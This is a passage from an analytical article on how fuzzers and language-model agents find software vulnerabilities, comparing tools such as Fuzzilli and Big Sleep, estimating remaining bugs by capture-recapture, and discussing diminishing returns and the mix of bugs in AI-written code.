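The detector is as good as before at finding each kind of bug, but by finding the familiar ones it has shifted the distribution of the remaining bugs towards the kind it usually misses.

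Precision falls too. If every pass raises 500 false alarms, the share of reports that are real bugs drops from 60% to 24% and then to 8%. A reliable oracle would reject the false alarms, but many of the remaining bugs may have no such oracle. Anthropic points out that logic bugs, for example, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

But when researchers publish write-ups of the 20 unfamiliar bugs from the first pass, those write-ups can enter the training data of later models, which may then find similar bugs more easily.

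### Bugs that a detector keeps missing

The table probably overstates how many familiar bugs the later passes find, because it is calculated as if the ones the detector missed were no harder to find than the rest. Suppose instead that each pass has a 95% chance of finding each of 600 familiar bugs and a 50% chance of finding each of the other 300. The average is still 80%, and the first pass still leaves 180 familiar bugs. But 150 of those are from the harder group, so the second pass finds about 104 of the 180, or 58%.

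In general, if r is the average chance of finding a bug and Var(p) is the variance of that chance from bug to bug, the recall on bugs that the detector has missed once is

r − Var(p)/(1 − r).

The more the bugs differ in difficulty, the less a second pass finds.

*CRSBench Results*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, reports separate tests of a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and each project's own fuzzer on 304 known vulnerabilities in real programs, with three attempts each. A single attempt by the agent found 63% of the bugs on average. If all bugs were equally hard and the attempts independent, three attempts would have found 95%, but they found 80%, so the attempts tended to miss the same bugs. This tendency was stronger for the fuzzers. One attempt found 25% of the bugs on average, and three attempts found only 26%, compared with the 57% expected under the same assumptions.

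A different detector can do much better on the bugs that remain. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes two searches for bugs in radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs. The project, which pancake maintains, has over a million lines of code and a long history of static analysis and fuzzing. Early in 2026 pancake fixed every bug that OpenAI's Daybreak service had reported. In the autumn Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 372 more reports, and pancake found no false positives among them.

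The model probably accounts for part of the difference, since stronger models also found more bugs in OpenAI's Linux search. But pancake also credits Anthropic's software for running and checking the program, along with a prompt written with the help of another model. Some of the bugs may be in code written after the Daybreak scan.

### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli

Detectors that work in different ways should miss fewer of the same bugs. Google uses two very different detectors on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep is an agent built on a language model. Groß (2026) compared their results for Project Zero in *Fuzzers vs. AI*.

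Both tools look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new commits, and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026:

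| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 441 |
| Vulnerabilities only | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

The lead between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli changes with each filter applied to their reports. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. These were real faults but had little effect on security. Fuzzilli's count falls mainly at the last filter, partly because ClusterFuzz doesn't always detect duplicates. In one case it apparently filed an old bug as new because the crash looked slightly different, then closed the report the same day when the test case stopped working. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie.

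The overlap between the tools' reports was 25%. Groß says this way of counting tends to underestimate overlap, probably in part because once a developer fixes a bug that one tool reported, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test whether both tools could in principle have found the same ones. In those experiments, the overlap was about 60%, which still leaves many bugs that only one of the two could find.

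The way Fuzzilli works suggests which bugs it will miss. It keeps a corpus, a collection of short programs that each made V8 run some code the others hadn't. It makes a random change to one of them and runs the result. Slides from HITCON, a Taiwanese security conference, include a program much like this one:

```js
function f(x) {
    const list = [x, x, x];
    return list.slice(1);
}
f(13.37);
```

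A mutation might change the `1` to another number or replace `slice` with another method. The slides describe the programs a fuzzer tries as basically one mutation away from its corpus. Fuzzilli will rarely reach a bug that needs five unusual operations together unless the intermediate programs also run new code and are therefore added to the corpus. A model that has read the commit can write all five operations at once. A generator of JavaScript programs is also unlikely to find the configuration faults.

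Fuzzilli, on the other hand, can find a bug without a theory of what is wrong, so it should have the advantage when a change looks correct and fails only through an interaction with distant code that a reviewer of the commit wouldn't suspect.

The near-tie is a big change from 2024, when Big Sleep found its first real vulnerability, a buffer overflow in SQLite. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers could not find that bug by conventional fuzzing. But the team thought at the time that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as its agent, and Fuzzilli is that kind of fuzzer.

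### Estimating how many bugs remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking later how many of a second catch carry the mark. The method, called capture and recapture, also works for bugs. Suppose one detector finds n₁ bugs, another finds n₂, and m bugs are on both lists. If the second detector finds the same share of the first one's bugs as of all N bugs, then m/n₁ = n₂/N, and so

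N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The estimated number of bugs that neither has found is (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m. A small overlap therefore implies that many bugs remain.

To apply this to V8, we need to know what the overlap is a percentage of. A 25% overlap could be a share of all the distinct bugs or a share of one tool's bugs, and the difference matters a great deal:

| Overlap | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated still undiscovered |
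|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all distinct bugs | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% of Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 180 | 107 |
| 60% of all distinct bugs | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% of Fuzzilli's 37 | 22 | 75 | 15 |

The 60% comes from a different set of vulnerabilities, so the last two rows only illustrate what a larger overlap would mean. The estimates range from 3 to 107, so we can't use this method to tell whether V8's new code has only a few undiscovered bugs or more undiscovered bugs than discovered ones.

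Several of the method's assumptions also fail here. The method requires a fixed set of bugs, but programmers add and fix bugs every day. It also requires us to match the two lists exactly, but ClusterFuzz sometimes fails to recognise a repeat. Groß's counts also leave out reports marked as duplicates, so a bug that both tools found may count for only one of them.

The most serious problem is that the estimate assumes the two tools find bugs independently. Some bugs are easy for any tool to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the tools have very different strengths, each finds bugs that the other tends to miss, which makes the estimate too high. Both effects may be present in V8, and nobody knows which is larger.

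CRSBench shows how large the error can be, because its total number of bugs is known. The fuzzers found 80 bugs, the agent found 244, and 74 were found by both. The formula gives a total of 264, which would leave 14 undiscovered, but the true total is 304, so the two had missed 54. The fuzzers had mostly found easy bugs. The agent found 93% of the fuzzers' bugs but only 76% of the others, so the overlap made the search look more complete than it was.

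### Three models, three lists

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a test in which three language models produced almost entirely different lists of bugs. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. All three used the same search framework, code version and validation process. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that attackers can't reach. Only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, while 20 appeared in two and 100 in just one.

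Echo concludes that the choice of model determines which bugs a team will find. But three searches by the same model might produce lists that differ just as much. Suppose there are N issues, and each of three searches independently finds any one of them with probability p. The expected numbers are then

one search only: 3Np(1 − p)²
exactly two: 3Np²(1 − p)
all three: Np³.

With p = 1/6 and N = 288, these formulas give 100, 20 and 1.3, almost exactly Echo's result. The counts therefore fit three equally capable models that search at random and have no special blind spots. They would also fit models with different blind spots, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

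Running each model several times would show whether the search is mostly random or the models have different blind spots. If it is mostly random, three runs of Mythos should have about as little in common as Echo's three lists. If the blind spots differ, runs of the same model should agree with each other much more than with runs of another model. CRSBench suggests a mixture of the two, at least for Claude Opus 4.6 on known bugs. Repeated attempts raised the share found from 63% to 80%, so chance mattered, but 80% is well below the 95% that chance alone would give.

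Some of the disagreement in Echo's test also arose because the models judged the same behaviour differently. GLM rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed the behaviour but treated it as documented and harmless. Testing showed that its severity was low. If such cases are common, the models may overlap more in what they notice than in what they list as issues. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and testing confirmed 31 at that level.

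Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, warns that a defender who relies on one model may never find a bug that an attacker finds with another. If the search is largely random, this could happen even when both use the same model.

### Why each new bug costs more

Researchers have studied diminishing returns most thoroughly for fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. If a hundredfold increase reveals five new bugs, five more will take another hundredfold increase.

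If a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug, a fuzzer needs about a million inputs to find it. A bug with a one-in-a-billion chance takes a thousand times as many. If a program has about the same number of bugs at each tenfold step in rarity, every tenfold increase in inputs reveals about the same number of new bugs.

Böhme and Falk simulated running the fuzzers on more machines by compressing the timing of their recorded runs, which assumes that machines can share work perfectly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so finding new bugs probably takes more machines than the simulation suggests.

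Coverage, the amount of a program's code that a fuzzer has run, grows in a similar way. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage kept rising but at a slowing rate, roughly with the logarithm of time.

These results apply to more of the same fuzzing, and a change of method can make bugs easier to find again. A fuzzer reaches a library through a fuzz target, a small program that passes generated inputs to some of the library's functions. Google (2024) automatically extended coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, in one case from 77 lines to 5,434. This found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google says the existing fuzz targets could not have found it. No input to those targets could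 reach the flawed code, so running them on more machines would not have helped.

Similar limits may apply to agents. If a model never checks code against a certain rule, running it more times won't find violations of that rule.

### New code refills the pool

So far the depletion example has assumed that nobody adds new bugs. Suppose instead that programmers add 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar bugs every year, and that the detector makes one pass a year, finding 80% of the familiar bugs in the program and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Eventually each pass finds as many bugs of each kind as programmers add in a year, and leaves about 23 familiar and 40 unfamiliar ones in the program. 90% of the bugs found each year are then familiar, although 64% of those left after each pass are unfamiliar.

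AI-written code could change these proportions. If it doubled the number of new familiar bugs, each pass would leave 45 familiar bugs and still 40 unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar share would fall to 47%. A detector that is good at familiar bugs would have more of them to find each year.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) shows that models introduce familiar bugs. Veracode, which sells code scanning, gave models 80 functions in four programming languages, each with a gap and a comment describing what the missing code should do. Every gap had a safe and an unsafe solution, and the prompt didn't mention security. Veracode used its own scanner to check the results. The 11 models in the latest round produced a safe solution 56% of the time on average, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report.

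The averages by weakness class, which seem to include older models too, vary widely. Models wrote safe code in 87% of the tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on SQL injection, but in only 15% of those on cross-site scripting and 12% of those on log injection, in which an attacker's text can create false entries in a program's log. The four classes had equal numbers of tasks, so cross-site scripting and log injection accounted for about 85% of all the flaws.

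Veracode's explanation is that a model can learn one safe way to write a database query and use it everywhere, but to prevent cross-site scripting it has to know whether text came from a visitor and where the program will display it. The test showed each model a single function, whereas a coding agent can read the rest of the program, so Veracode goes too far in calling this an architectural limitation. The test also had no comparison group of human programmers, so it can't show how AI has changed the mix of bugs.

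AI-written repairs can add bug variants. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. The models seldom closed every known route to a flaw without making unwanted changes to the program's behaviour, and they often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths. In CRSBench, by contrast, three coding agents produced successful patches in 86% to 87% of attempts. Those bugs may have been simpler, and a patch only had to stop the known attacks and pass the project's tests.

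An incomplete patch leaves behind a bug similar to one the project has already patched. The unchecked call in Ghostscript was such a bug, and Claude found it by reading the old fix.

### Choosing and combining detectors

For a team that already has one detector, the number of new bugs a second one adds matters more than the total it finds. In CRSBench, adding the agent to the fuzzers brought 170 more bugs, while adding the fuzzers to the agent brought only six. Fuzzilli adds much more to Big Sleep, probably because it was designed for JavaScript engines. If the overlap is 25% of all distinct bugs, Fuzzilli contributed about 21 beyond Big Sleep's 45. Groß recommends using both approaches.

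Detectors can also work together during a search. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a system that runs agents alongside Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. The agents supply inputs that reach new parts of the program, and the fuzzer mutates them. The fuzzer also passes promising inputs to an agent that tries to complete an attack, then mutates the agent's failed attempts in case one was nearly right. This combination may find bugs that neither the agents nor the fuzzer would find alone.

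Of 51 vulnerabilities from CRSBench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 at about $11 per attempt, and GLM-5.1 found 43 at about $2. Five attempts with GLM-5.1 therefore cost about as much as one with Opus. Those extra attempts could find the missing four if GLM-5.1 missed them by chance rather than consistently. A team can check by repeating the search a few times and counting the new bugs from each run. When the count drops close to zero, it makes sense to change the model, the fuzz targets or the kind of check.

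The team should also consider which bugs its attackers use. Verma compared the vulnerabilities credited to AI with those from 2026 that somebody had turned into working attacks. Memory corruption accounts for half or more of the AI finds but made up only 9.5% of the weaknesses behind those attacks, while injection, which is rare among the AI finds, made up 24.3%. Much of this difference may come from which software people chose to scan, but a company that runs mostly web applications would still be unwise to choose a detector by the number of memory errors it has found. It could learn more by removing a few ownership checks from a copy of its own code and counting how many of the missing checks the detector reports.
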